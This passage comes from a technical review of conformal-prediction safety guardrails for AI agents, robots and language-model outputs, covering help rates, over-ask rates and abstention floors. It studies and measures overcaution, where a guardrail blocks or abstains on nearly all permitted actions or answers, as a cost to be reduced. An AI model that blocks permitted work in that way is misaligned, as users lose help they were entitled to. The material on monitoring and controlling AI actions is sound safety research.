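Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail with the committee of theories in a simple bandit game. An agent chooses among ten actions, called arms, each with ten known binary features. A hidden binary vector determines which features are valuable. The reward for an arm is the number of valuable features it has, plus normal noise with variance 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The game models a conflict between profit and safety, because the arms with the highest expected reward are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

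Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a theory. The agent starts with equal belief in all of them and updates after every reward. It prefers arms with a high expected reward but picks among them at random. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which reject an arm when the following estimate of its harm probability exceeds a limit C:

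- The first guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Its guarantee assumes independent data and distinct theories, and neither assumption holds in the game.
- The second takes the highest harm probability among all theories that pass the posterior cutoff β.
- The third averages the harm probability over the posterior.
- The fourth "cheats" by using the true theory.

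When β was close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost all actions, even at the looser limits, and both explosions and rewards were rare. When β was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, its results were similar to those of the posterior average. The first guardrail was about as cautious as the second was with a low β.

An arm with five of the ten features shows why so many arms fail. The explosion threshold is the expected reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Before any observations, the five-feature arm has a 14 per cent chance of exploding, averaged across all 1,024 vectors. But if β is below 1/1,024, the guardrail retains every vector, including those in which all five features are valuable. Under these vectors, the arm has an average reward of 5 and an 81 per cent chance of exploding.

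At a limit of 10 per cent, only arms with at most two features pass this worst-case test at the start. In 57 per cent of episodes, every arm has more than two features, so the episode ends before the first action. The agent then never collects the rewards that could rule out the theories that predict harm.

This experiment provides no direct evidence about poor posteriors, because the agent can compute its posterior exactly over only 1,024 theories. The guardrail also has no conformal step. Bengio and colleagues use α for the posterior cutoff called β here. This cutoff is not a miscoverage rate, and nobody calibrated it on cases with known answers.

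Both posterior error and the decision to act on the worst retained theory can therefore cause overcaution. More accurate inference could not have reduced the rejections in this game.

For this game, the guarantee is vacuous once the cutoff β reaches 0.001. In a test with randomly chosen arms and no rejections, larger cutoffs still gave an estimate at or above the true harm probability much more often than the guarantee requires. This high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, a large β usually gave an estimate that was too low.

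### Robots that ask for help

Robot planners provide more evidence on how the base model affects a conformal safety check. In these systems, a robot that doesn't act asks a person for help, so large sets raise the help rate, the share of decisions on which the robot asks.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known system, KnowNo. A language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for a step not on the list. The model then gives each letter a probability, and the conformity score is one minus the probability of the correct letter. Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios. If the conformal set for a new instruction contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, a person chooses among them.

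The coverage guarantee then becomes a guarantee of success, if the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The sets contain actions rather than states of the world, and the robot asks about any ambiguity, whether or not it is dangerous.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, added a reasoning step before calibration. Their system retrieves three worked examples, each explaining which options were valid and why, and the language model explains its own options before choosing. This doesn't require training the model. They also measured an over-ask rate, the share of unambiguous instructions on which the robot asks for help. The table gives results for a success target of 85 per cent.

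| Method and tasks | Base model | Help rate | Over-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, office kitchen | PaLM-2L | 67% | – |
| KnowNo, office kitchen | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 67% | – |
| KnowNo, office kitchen | GPT-3.5 | 86% | – |
| KnowNo, household tasks with hazards | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 89% |
| KnowNo, household tasks with hazards | GPT-4 | 78% | 51% |
| Introspective, same household tasks | GPT-3.5 | 72% | 9% |
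| Introspective, same household tasks | GPT-4 | 63% | 6% |

Success rates were between 84 and 88 per cent in every row, so the rows differ mainly in how often the robot asked for help. In the kitchen tests, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B. Ren and colleagues explain that KnowNo compensates for a weaker model by asking for human help more often. Instruction tuning reduced the average size of PaLM-2L's sets from 2.22 options to 1.86 without changing the help rate. It mainly shrank sets of three or four options, and the robot still asks for help when two options remain.

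Some of the questions are necessary because the instruction is ambiguous. Liang and colleagues tested ambiguous and unambiguous instructions separately, using additional test sets of 200 each. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, a better base model, cut KnowNo's help rate on unambiguous instructions from 67 to 37 per cent, but barely changed it on ambiguous ones, where it went from 87 to 86 per cent.

Changes outside the base model mattered just as much. In the kitchen, a simpler method that adds options to the set until their total probability passes a threshold needed an 81 per cent help rate to match KnowNo's success with the same model. On the household tasks with hazards, retrieved explanations reduced GPT-3.5's over-ask rate by 80 percentage points, while replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, without explanations, reduced it by 37.

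Liang and colleagues also had the model generate its set of valid options directly, without a conformal step and therefore without a conformal guarantee. With GPT-4 and retrieved explanations, this set contained the user's intention in 97 per cent of household tasks and matched the valid options exactly in 93 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the conformal sets. The letter probabilities evidently lose information that the model's direct answer contains, so part of the overcaution comes from the score.

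The overall success rates overstate how reliable the robots were when they acted without asking for help. With KnowNo and GPT-4, the sets contained the user's intention in 85 per cent of household tasks, but the robot was wrong in 35 per cent of the cases where it did not ask. With introspective planning, it was wrong in 22 per cent of such cases. In safety-critical scenarios, such as heating a bowl in a microwave when one of the bowls is metal, 64 per cent of KnowNo's sets included an unsafe option, which the robot could then offer to the person it asked for help.

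### When the help rate reaches 100 per cent

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) provides the clearest case of a vacuous set in robot planning. The study used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, to guide a simulated robot through a grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. At each step the robot chooses one of six actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. The coverage target was 95 per cent for the whole mission.

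Without further training, the model put high confidence in a wrong action on every question. Calibration therefore produced sets containing all six actions at every step, so the robot always asked for help. Coverage was 100 per cent, but the guarantee held only because a person made every decision.

| Base model | Average set size | Help rate | Missions without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.00 | 100% | 0% |
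| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.14 | 12.7% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning that also penalizes large sets | 1.11 | 9.7% | 50% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model only to predict the correct action, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The penalty on large sets removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. Both fine-tuned models covered 98.7 per cent of missions, which is above the target.

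With ordinary fine-tuning, the help rate rose from 3.7 per cent at a coverage target of 85 per cent to 14.4 per cent at a target of 96 per cent. The extra penalty reduced the help rate by 72 per cent at the lower target but by only 7 per cent at the higher one.

Risk accumulates over missions with many steps. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each one by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. Wang and colleagues use the same rule. A single bad step then determines a mission's score, which makes the threshold permissive at every step. In a food-sorting task with a real robot arm and a 75 per cent success target, KnowNo asked for help on 58 per cent of steps, and 92 per cent of trials included at least one question. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies a similar worst-case score to a vision-language model that checks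 a robot's behaviour, taking the lowest probability over every call to the model and every acceptable answer.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the set

A developer can also skip the set and calibrate the decision to act. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for agents that operate a mobile phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the phone executes the action only if the score is at or below a threshold τ. On n calibration actions with known outcomes, the threshold is the largest value that satisfies

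(number of harmful actions with a score of at most τ, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the calibration actions and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the system executes a harmful action is then at most α.

In the Gaussian example, this rule avoids much of the overcaution. Suppose that at most 0.1 per cent of all cases, or 100 in 100,000, may be both permitted and harmful. With the exact posterior, a guardrail with 99.9 per cent sets permits 31 per cent of cases, and only about 2 in 100,000 are both permitted and harmful. Calibrating a threshold on the posterior mean reaches the limit and permits 52 per cent. The result is the same with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, since both rank the cases correctly, whereas the sets permit 3 per cent of cases with a slope of 0.5 and none with a slope of 0.2.

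Direct calibration cannot help with slope 0, where every case has the same score, or with slope −0.9, where the most dangerous cases look safest. It also requires calibration data labelled for harm, and the result applies only to one definition of harm and one source of proposed actions. A conformal set for θ can be used with any action and any definition of harm without new calibration. Both methods need the same minimum number of calibration examples.

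Feng and colleagues state that setting α to 1 per cent ensures that no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula bounds harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, which is a weaker guarantee. If the system executes a tenth of the proposals, up to 10 per cent of the executed actions could be harmful. They do note that a harm rate near zero is trivial to achieve by executing nothing.

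The tests also show that the risk model still matters. Without the mechanism that ties the risk score to the user's original goal, keeping harm below 5 per cent required a much more conservative threshold. A version that scored the screen without the specific action could not distinguish a harmless "Cancel" from an irreversible "Confirm Transfer", and it gave worse trade-offs at every threshold. The full system intervened unnecessarily at a rate of 19 per cent in a set of 150 harmful tasks and 0.4 per cent in a matched set of benign ones.

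*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moves calibration further from individual predictions. It calibrates the level of uncertainty at which a robot asks an expert for help, judging each level by whether the robot completes the whole task. This accounts for how one uncertain decision changes the situations that follow.

### Guardrails with learned world models

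No published experiment appears to vary the quality of an amortized posterior while keeping the calibration fixed in a system that also has a conformal step and a harm-based guardrail. The closest test is in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026). The robots in that paper use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a latent state (a list of numbers) and predicts how that state will change after an action. An encoder infers the current latent state from the latest image in a single pass, much as an amortized posterior does.

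The filter works as follows at each step:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image.
2. It uses the recent distances to set a radius. Each miss makes later sets larger, and each success allows them to shrink.
3. It draws a ball with this radius around the predicted next state and searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value.
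4. If that value is at or below a threshold, a backup policy takes over from the robot's normal one.

Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that has to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They counted successes, failures and incompletions (episodes in which the robot neither finished the task nor caused an accident). With the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the alternatives. They then made the model less accurate by changing its time scale or giving it outdated images. The filter kept the highest success rate, but incompletions rose. Cao and Bansal attribute this to the robot's normal policy, which had not learned to resume the task after the filter intervened.

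One of the alternatives is more severely overcautious. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use conformal prediction to set a limit on the world model's uncertainty and treat every state above the limit as unsafe. In Cao and Bansal's test with a degraded world model, this filter had the fewest failures, but it triggered the backup policy repeatedly until the robot stalled, and many episodes remained incomplete.

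Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large ball would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The cap avoids some of this problem but weakens the guarantee. With the settings for the simulated arm, their theorem allows the set to miss the latent state on up to 47 per cent of steps in a 100-step run (30 per cent, plus 17 percentage points that depend on the run's length), and this limit holds for only 95 per cent of runs. The theorem also limits only how often the set misses the latent state and doesn't bound the probability of an accident.

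The rise in incompletions is consistent with the Gaussian example, in which a worse model leads to wider sets and fewer permitted actions. But degrading the world model also changed the errors used to set the radius, the predictions the filter checked and the situations the robot reached. A cleaner test would give several approximate posteriors the same calibration data, target coverage and harm limit, then compare the share of actions permitted and the harm among those actions.

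## Language-model filters: empty answers and forced abstention

A language-model filter deletes doubtful claims from an answer or withholds the whole answer. Its abstention rate, the share of inputs for which the user gets nothing, corresponds to the rate at which a guardrail rejects actions. Like that rate, it can approach 100 per cent while the guarantee holds. Part of the abstention comes from the score that ranks the outputs, and part from the language model's own error rate, which no score can change.

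The scores in these studies are confidence signals, such as a model's stated confidence in a claim or the agreement between repeated answers, rather than approximate posteriors. The results are therefore evidence about ordering errors in general, not amortized inference specifically. Most of the tested models are small or several years old, so the measured rates do not describe current frontier systems, although the formulas apply to any model.

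### Deleting claims until the rest is true

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced conformal factuality filtering, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes an answer, and a further prompt splits it into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number. Here a higher number means that the claim is more likely to be true.
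3. The filter deletes every claim below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

To set the threshold, annotators label each claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. An answer's conformity score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims, which lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Split conformal prediction then picks the threshold from these conformity scores. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

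A single false claim with a high score can force the filter to remove most of an answer. Suppose five claims have scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one scored 0.8 is false. A threshold that removes it also removes the two true claims with lower scores. At a 90 per cent target, the threshold has to exceed the score of the highest-scoring false claim in about nine of ten calibration answers. If that requires a threshold of 0.92, the filter returns nothing for a new answer whose highest-scoring claim has a score of 0.9.

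The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct. The proof needs a threshold that is safe for every answer, including one in which every claim is false, and only a threshold that deletes every claim meets this condition. A filter can therefore satisfy the guarantee by always returning an empty answer. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the outputs may be "uninformative or even empty".

Their own results were better than that. They applied the filter to GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. The most useful score counted how many of five additional answers contained the same claim. With this score, the filter raised the share of short biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80 per cent, while keeping about half of the claims. On questions from a search engine, it gained about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of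 the claims, and on competition mathematics it made a similar gain by removing only a tenth. At the 80 per cent target for biographies, most answers lost about half of their claims, so the filter was not reaching the target just by removing every claim from the difficult answers.

Even a non-empty answer can lose much of its value. The original biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist, described his party membership, political campaigns and historical research. The filtered version gave only his years of birth and death, his region of origin and his occupation as a political activist.

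### How often nothing is left

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what remains after filtering when the language model receives a reference text along with the question. They used biographies paired with the person's Wikipedia page, competition mathematics paired with notes on the required background, and search questions paired with a passage containing the answer. The scorers included models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

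Two proposed measures expose empty answers. The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty outputs that contain no false claim. As with vacuous sets, all the errors fall on the non-empty outputs, so non-vacuous factuality is lower than overall factuality. A further measure, sufficient correctness, records whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

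At high factuality targets, the filters kept few true claims with any of the scorers, and the filters' empty outputs made them much less useful. Giving the scorer the reference text raised the non-empty rate, especially at high targets. Asking for a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict also helped, as did averaging several responses. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or to highlight evidence gave no consistent benefit.

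Larger scorers were not reliably better. Performance improved with size among the Llama models but not among the SmolLM2 models. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) sometimes did better than larger ones, and on all three datasets it preserved sufficient answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model.

A much smaller model, with 184 million parameters and trained to judge whether one text supports another (entailment), matched the language-model scorers on biographies in both non-empty rate and sufficient correctness. But on mathematics, the language-model scorers kept more claims and left fewer answers empty. Chen and colleagues report that the smaller model uses more than a hundred times less computation. Their estimates for a single call give a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b, but this would rise to about 150 if the language model averaged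 five calls.

Convincing falsehoods caused a sharp rise in empty answers. Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with false ones written by a language model, keeping only false claims that the model classified as something it might have written. When these made up 25 per cent of the claims in the test answers but none in the calibration answers, factuality fell below the target. Adding the same share to the calibration answers brought factuality back to the target, but the non-empty rate dropped steeply, especially on mathematics. On search questions, the outputs were frequently empty.

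A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each answer has nine true claims and one false one. Scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. At a 90 per cent target, about 1 per cent of answers are empty. If two of the nine true claims are instead false but still have a mean score of 1, the threshold rises from 1.3 to 2.65 and 63 per cent of answers are empty.

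### The abstention floor

When a system can only release or withhold a whole output, the model's error rate sets a minimum abstention rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives this minimum from the base risk μ, which is the average loss if the system releases everything; the target α, which is the highest acceptable average loss among released outputs; and M, which is the largest loss an output can have. The argument applies when α is below both μ and M.

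Let p be the share of outputs that the system releases. If it meets the target, the released outputs contribute at most αp to the base risk. The withheld ones contribute at most M(1 − p), because none of them can have a loss above M. Adding the two gives

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and solving for the withheld share gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

The derivation does not depend on the score or the amount of calibration data, so the floor holds even for a system given every loss in advance.

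In one of Kotte's tests, models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The loss was 0 for a perfect list and 1 for a list with nothing correct. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had a base risk of 0.24, so its floor at a target of 0.10 is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6 per cent. For a model with 3 billion parameters and a base risk of 0.42, the floor is 0.32/0.90, or 35.6 per cent. The same calculation gives the following floors for other tasks.

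| Task | Base risk, 3 billion parameters | Floor | Base risk, 72 billion parameters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles | 0.42 | 35.6% | 0.24 | 15.6% |
| Trivia questions | 0.55 | 50.0% | 0.27 | 18.9% |
| Search-engine questions | 0.84 | 82.2% | 0.70 | 66.7% |
| Humanities exam questions | 0.35 | 27.8% | 0.17 | 7.8% |

A smaller maximum loss M raises the minimum share of outputs a model must withhold, because each withheld output removes less loss. If M were 0.6 instead of 1, the model with a base risk of 0.24 would have to withhold at least 28 per cent of its outputs.

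### Costs above the floor

Kotte splits the lowest achievable abstention rate into the floor and two additional gaps. The dispersion gap comes from the spread of the losses. The system can reach the floor only if enough outputs have the maximum loss, because withholding those outputs removes the most loss. If many outputs are only partly wrong, the system has to withhold more of them. The ordering gap arises when the score fails to rank the outputs by their loss.

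With a base risk of 0.5, a target of 0.25 and a maximum loss of 1, the floor on abstention is 33 per cent. If every output is either perfect or completely wrong, a filter with a perfect score reaches that floor. If the losses are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same filter has to withhold the worse half of the outputs, so the dispersion gap is 17 percentage points. An uninformative score adds an ordering gap of 50 points, which brings abstention to 100 per cent.

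An uninformative score has no relation to the loss, so the outputs released at any threshold are a random sample, and their average loss is still μ. If μ is above the target α, the system can meet the target only by abstaining on every input.

This result depends on how the guarantee defines risk. Kotte limits the average loss among released outputs, whereas other methods, including the rule for phone agents in the previous section, limit the share of all inputs that get a wrong output. The minimum abstention rates below assume that each output is either right or wrong, the base risk is 0.24, and the limit is 0.10.

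| Score | Limit applies to released outputs | Limit applies to all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 15.6% | 14% |
| Uninformative | 100% | 58% |

When the error limit applies to all inputs, withholding outputs at random also reduces the number of errors. The system can therefore release 42 per cent of its outputs even though 24 per cent of those will be wrong.

Abstention was well above the floor in many of Kotte's tests. On trivia questions with a target of 0.20, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters had floors of 44, 31 and 18 per cent, but withheld 64, 49 and 27 per cent of their answers with the best available score. Each answer was either right or wrong, so there was no dispersion gap, and the excess must come from imperfect ordering and the safety margin for limited calibration data. At a target of 0.10, the model with 14 billion parameters had a floor of 27 per cent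 but withheld 99 per cent of its answers. These figures come from Kotte's original run and may differ somewhat from results with the corrected threshold search used for the main counts.

A guarantee that survives changes in the data can require withholding even more outputs. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations, all with a base risk far above the target of 0.10. Ordinary calibration exceeded the target in 14 of them. A monitor that receives the true loss of every output, including the withheld ones, exceeded it in none, but only by withholding practically everything, although the floors on withholding were 33 to 83 per cent. On data where the target was within reach, the same monitor released 65 to 97 per cent of outputs.

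### Combining scores or lowering the base risk

Developers can try to close the ordering gap by combining several confidence scores. Kotte trained a logistic regression on separate data to combine up to six scores, including token probabilities and the agreement among ten sampled answers. The combined score ranked outputs slightly better than the best single score in 23 of 34 combinations of model and dataset. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 for guessing). Compared with the best single score, the combined score raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and lowered it by 0.154 in the worst case.

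The combined score certified only configurations that a single score had also certified. A configuration is a combination of model, dataset, score and target. Certifying it means showing with 90 per cent confidence that some threshold keeps the risk among released outputs within the target. With the most powerful of three statistical tests, the combined score certified two configurations and the best single scores certified 13. In the two cases where both succeeded, combining the scores reduced abstention by about 2 percentage points.

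This is weak evidence against better scores because the improvement in ranking was tiny and Kotte's threshold search puts combined scores at a disadvantage. The search starts with the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration outputs and stops at the first threshold that fails the test. But 20 outputs are too few to certify a risk of 0.10, even if all of them are perfect. The three tests need about 150, 71 and 49 perfect outputs. A score that takes many different values can therefore fail at the first step, however well it ranks the outputs. Agreement among ten samples takes only eleven values, so its first threshold can release many more outputs.

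Lower base risk had a clearer effect. Averaged across tasks, the base risk of the Qwen2.5 models fell from 49 per cent with 3 billion parameters to 43 per cent with 7 billion and 36 per cent with 14 billion. For names in news articles, the model with 72 billion parameters could be certified at a target of 0.25, just above its base risk of 0.24, and at 0.30 it withheld nothing. The most powerful test certified 80 of the 716 configurations with strict targets, between 0.05 and 0.20, and 72 of those 80 involved extracting fields from structured documents, where the base risk averaged 3 per cent.

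Chen and colleagues' finding that larger scorers were not reliably better is compatible with this, because they varied the model that scores the claims and kept the model that writes the answers fixed. In Kotte's tests, the larger model also wrote the output, so it made fewer errors for a filter to catch.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, provide a formula that separates the two effects. Their system samples 16 chains of reasoning for each question, takes a vote on the final answer and abstains if the winning share is too low. Calibration limits wrong answers to a share α of all questions. Let A be the accuracy of the vote without abstention, and let Δ be the share of correct answers that pass the threshold minus the share of wrong answers that pass it. If the system uses its whole error allowance, the share of questions it answers is

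α / (1 − A) + A·Δ

The first term depends only on the base accuracy. The second grows in proportion to Δ, which measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Gu and colleagues compared a simple majority vote with one weighted by a reward model, a network that rates each chain of reasoning. On the hardest mathematics problems, both votes gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of about 53 per cent. Weighting raised the share of questions answered from 50 to 55 per cent at an error limit of 10 per cent, and from 39 to 45 per cent at a limit of 5 per cent. Since accuracy did not change, the gain must come from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. With a score that did not separate them at all, the formula gives a share of only 21 per cent at the 10 per cent limit.

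Most of the remaining abstention in this test was unavoidable with this model. Because 47 per cent of the votes were wrong and the error limit was 10 per cent, the system had to withhold at least 37 per cent of its answers. It withheld 45 per cent. On easier problems with Qwen3-14B, whose base accuracy was 87 to 89 per cent, weighting raised the share answered by at most 4 percentage points and once lowered it by 1 point.

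### A better score for image descriptions

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that a better score greatly reduced abstention in a filter for claims in image descriptions written by vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. An earlier method scores each claim with CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a text matches an image. *IntroConformal* instead asks the model that wrote the description whether the claim is true, and uses the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" as the score. This needs no additional training, unlike methods that train the score through the conformal step.

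Both scores were calibrated on 400 photographs of everyday scenes and tested on another 100. An answer counts as an abstention if the filter deletes all its claims.

| Model | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, "Yes" probability | Abstention, CLIP | Abstention, "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 57% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.52 | 0.76 | 65% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.52 | 0.72 | 51% | 13% |
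| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.51 | 0.74 | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.52 | 0.70 | 30% | 0% |

AUROC rose by 0.18 to 0.24, around 50 times the average gain from combining scores in Kotte's experiment. The model and its descriptions were the same in each comparison, so the lower abstention must come from the score. This filter also had more room for improvement because it can delete single claims. With a perfect score, it would leave something in every description that contains at least one true claim, whereas Kotte's systems have to withhold the whole output.

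The "Yes" probability also reduced abstention on invoices, from 77 to 40 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 68 to 53 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision. But on detailed descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, the "Yes" probability raised LLaVA-1.5's abstention from 61 to 78 per cent, even though it had a higher AUROC than CLIP (0.77 against 0.66). A score can rank claims better overall and still leave more answers empty, because the AUROC averages over all pairs of claims, while a strict threshold depends mainly on whether false claims are among those with the highest scores.

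For the two Qwen models, the filter had an abstention rate of zero because it left at least one claim in every description. It still removed a lot of correct information, and between 81 and 88 per cent of the claims it deleted were true.

The guarantee is also weaker than the nominal target of 10 per cent. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested each threshold at a risk of 10 per cent, but they searched through as many as 20,000 thresholds. Correcting for the search raises the guaranteed limit to 17 per cent, which holds with 90 per cent confidence. But the limited calibration data also make the filter stricter than the target requires. With 400 images, a threshold passes the test at 10 per cent only if the measured share of false claims is at most 4.6 per cent. This helps to explain why the filter with CLIP left 30 per cent of Qwen3-VL's descriptions empty, although the reported rates imply that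 fewer than 9 per cent of that model's claims were false before filtering.

### Empty answers caused by wrong labels

Errors in the calibration labels can also leave answers empty. Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly reversed some of the true and false labels for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday scenes and recalibrated the "Yes" probability. With 5 per cent of the labels reversed, abstention rose from 25 to 54 per cent, and with 15 per cent reversed it reached 77 per cent. The actual risk fell from 5.4 to less than 0.1 per cent. Some true claims with high scores were counted as false, so the filter needed a much higher threshold to reach the same apparent risk.

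Label errors of this size are plausible because language models often do the labelling. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of the automatic labels they checked. In Chen and colleagues' study, the labelling model agreed with two human annotators 76.5 and 77 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. Not every disagreement is an error by the model, but some of the empty answers in these experiments may come from the labels rather than the scores. A developer can test this by having people check the highest-scoring claims that were labelled false, since these influence the threshold most.

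## Intervention studies: using set size to choose or train the base model

After conformal calibration, every posterior meets the same coverage target, so a better posterior makes the result more useful only by making the sets smaller. A posterior that ranks the candidates better gives smaller sets, so developers should gain from better inference.

Without calibration, the worse posterior can look better. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.9, suppose one developer has the exact posterior and another has a posterior with slope 0.5 and a standard deviation a tenth of the exact one. Before calibration, their 90 per cent intervals are 1.43 and 0.14 wide, so the second posterior looks ten times as informative, but its intervals have only 10 per cent coverage. After calibration, the widths are 1.43 and 1.95, so the exact posterior gives the narrower intervals. Whether comparing calibrated widths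 leads developers to improve their inference depends on how easily they can shrink the sets in other ways.

### Choosing among posteriors by set size

Patel and colleagues turn this reward into a selection procedure called CANVI. The candidate posteriors can differ in their training objective, the shapes they can take or the length of training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw calibration pairs from the simulator and compute a threshold for each candidate.
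2. Simulate separate test observations and estimate the average volume of each candidate's sets.
3. Choose the candidate with the smallest average volume.
4. Draw a fresh calibration set of the same size and recompute the threshold for the chosen candidate.

The last step is necessary because the choice depends on the first calibration set. A candidate may have the smallest sets because it ranks parameters well, or because its calibration scores happened to be low. After selection, those scores are no longer exchangeable with the score of a new case.

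Suppose ten candidates are equally good, their scores are independent, and the calibration set has 99 pairs. Each threshold alone gives 90 per cent coverage on average. But choosing the candidate with the smallest sets means choosing the lowest of the ten thresholds, which gives only about 85 per cent. With 9,999 pairs, coverage is 89.5 per cent, so the loss is small when simulations are plentiful, and recalibration removes it entirely.

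The fresh threshold may be higher than the first one, which would make the chosen sets larger than they seemed. Patel and colleagues limit this effect with a theorem that extends a result by Yang and Kuchibhotla on selecting among conformal sets. Let V(q) be the average volume of candidate q's sets at its recalibrated threshold, T the number of candidates and N the size of each calibration set. With probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ),

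V(chosen) ≤ min over candidates of V(q) + Δ + 3LK [(log(4T/δ)/N)^(γ/2) + (2/N)^γ]

Here L limits how fast the volume changes with the threshold, and K and γ limit how fast the threshold changes with the coverage level. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Each approximate density is bounded, has three continuous derivatives and is not flat over any region. These conditions replace Yang and Kuchibhotla's direct assumption that volume changes smoothly with the threshold.
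- The joint density of parameters and observations is bounded.
- The threshold changes smoothly with the coverage level just above 1 − α, and N is large enough for the recalibrated threshold to stay in that range.
- With probability at least 1 − ε, the candidate with the smallest estimated volume is within Δ of the best.

Patel and colleagues derive the constant K only for the Gaussian example, where it is smallest for the exact posterior. They support the assumption about volume estimates with experiments on four benchmark tasks, where the estimates closely followed grid measurements as training progressed.

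If γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, comparing 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises the main error term by only 30 per cent, and using 100 times as many calibration pairs cuts it to a tenth. However, K is the largest value among the candidates, so one very poor posterior can loosen the bound for every choice.

The theorem compares the chosen posterior with the other candidates, not with the true posterior. On the ARCH time series, for example, a developer who had trained only the ELBO and IWBO posteriors would still get sets covering about two-thirds of the parameter space.

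### Training through the conformal step

Developers can also include set size in the training objective, an approach called conformal training. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version. At each training step, the method calibrates on half of a small batch of examples, builds sets for the other half and adjusts the network to make those sets smaller. Whether a label is in a set changes abruptly with the network's weights, so the method uses smooth approximations during training. The researchers then discard the training thresholds and calibrate the finished network in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee.

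The table shows the average number of labels per set at 99 per cent coverage. The probability score ranks labels by their predicted probability, and the cumulative score adds up the probabilities, starting with the largest.

| Dataset | Probability score, ordinary training | Probability score, conformal training | Cumulative score, ordinary training | Cumulative score, conformal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
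| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Conformal training reduced set size by 2 to 19 per cent with the probability score and by 11 to 32 per cent with the cumulative score. But on CIFAR100, a developer who started with the cumulative score could reduce set size more by switching to the probability score (from 16.62 to 10.63) than by retraining the network (from 16.62 to 12.73).

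When Stutz and colleagues trained networks from scratch, accuracy was sometimes 2 to 6 per cent lower than with ordinary training even though the sets were smaller. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the top label, while set size at 99 per cent coverage depends heavily on how the network ranks labels in the hardest cases.

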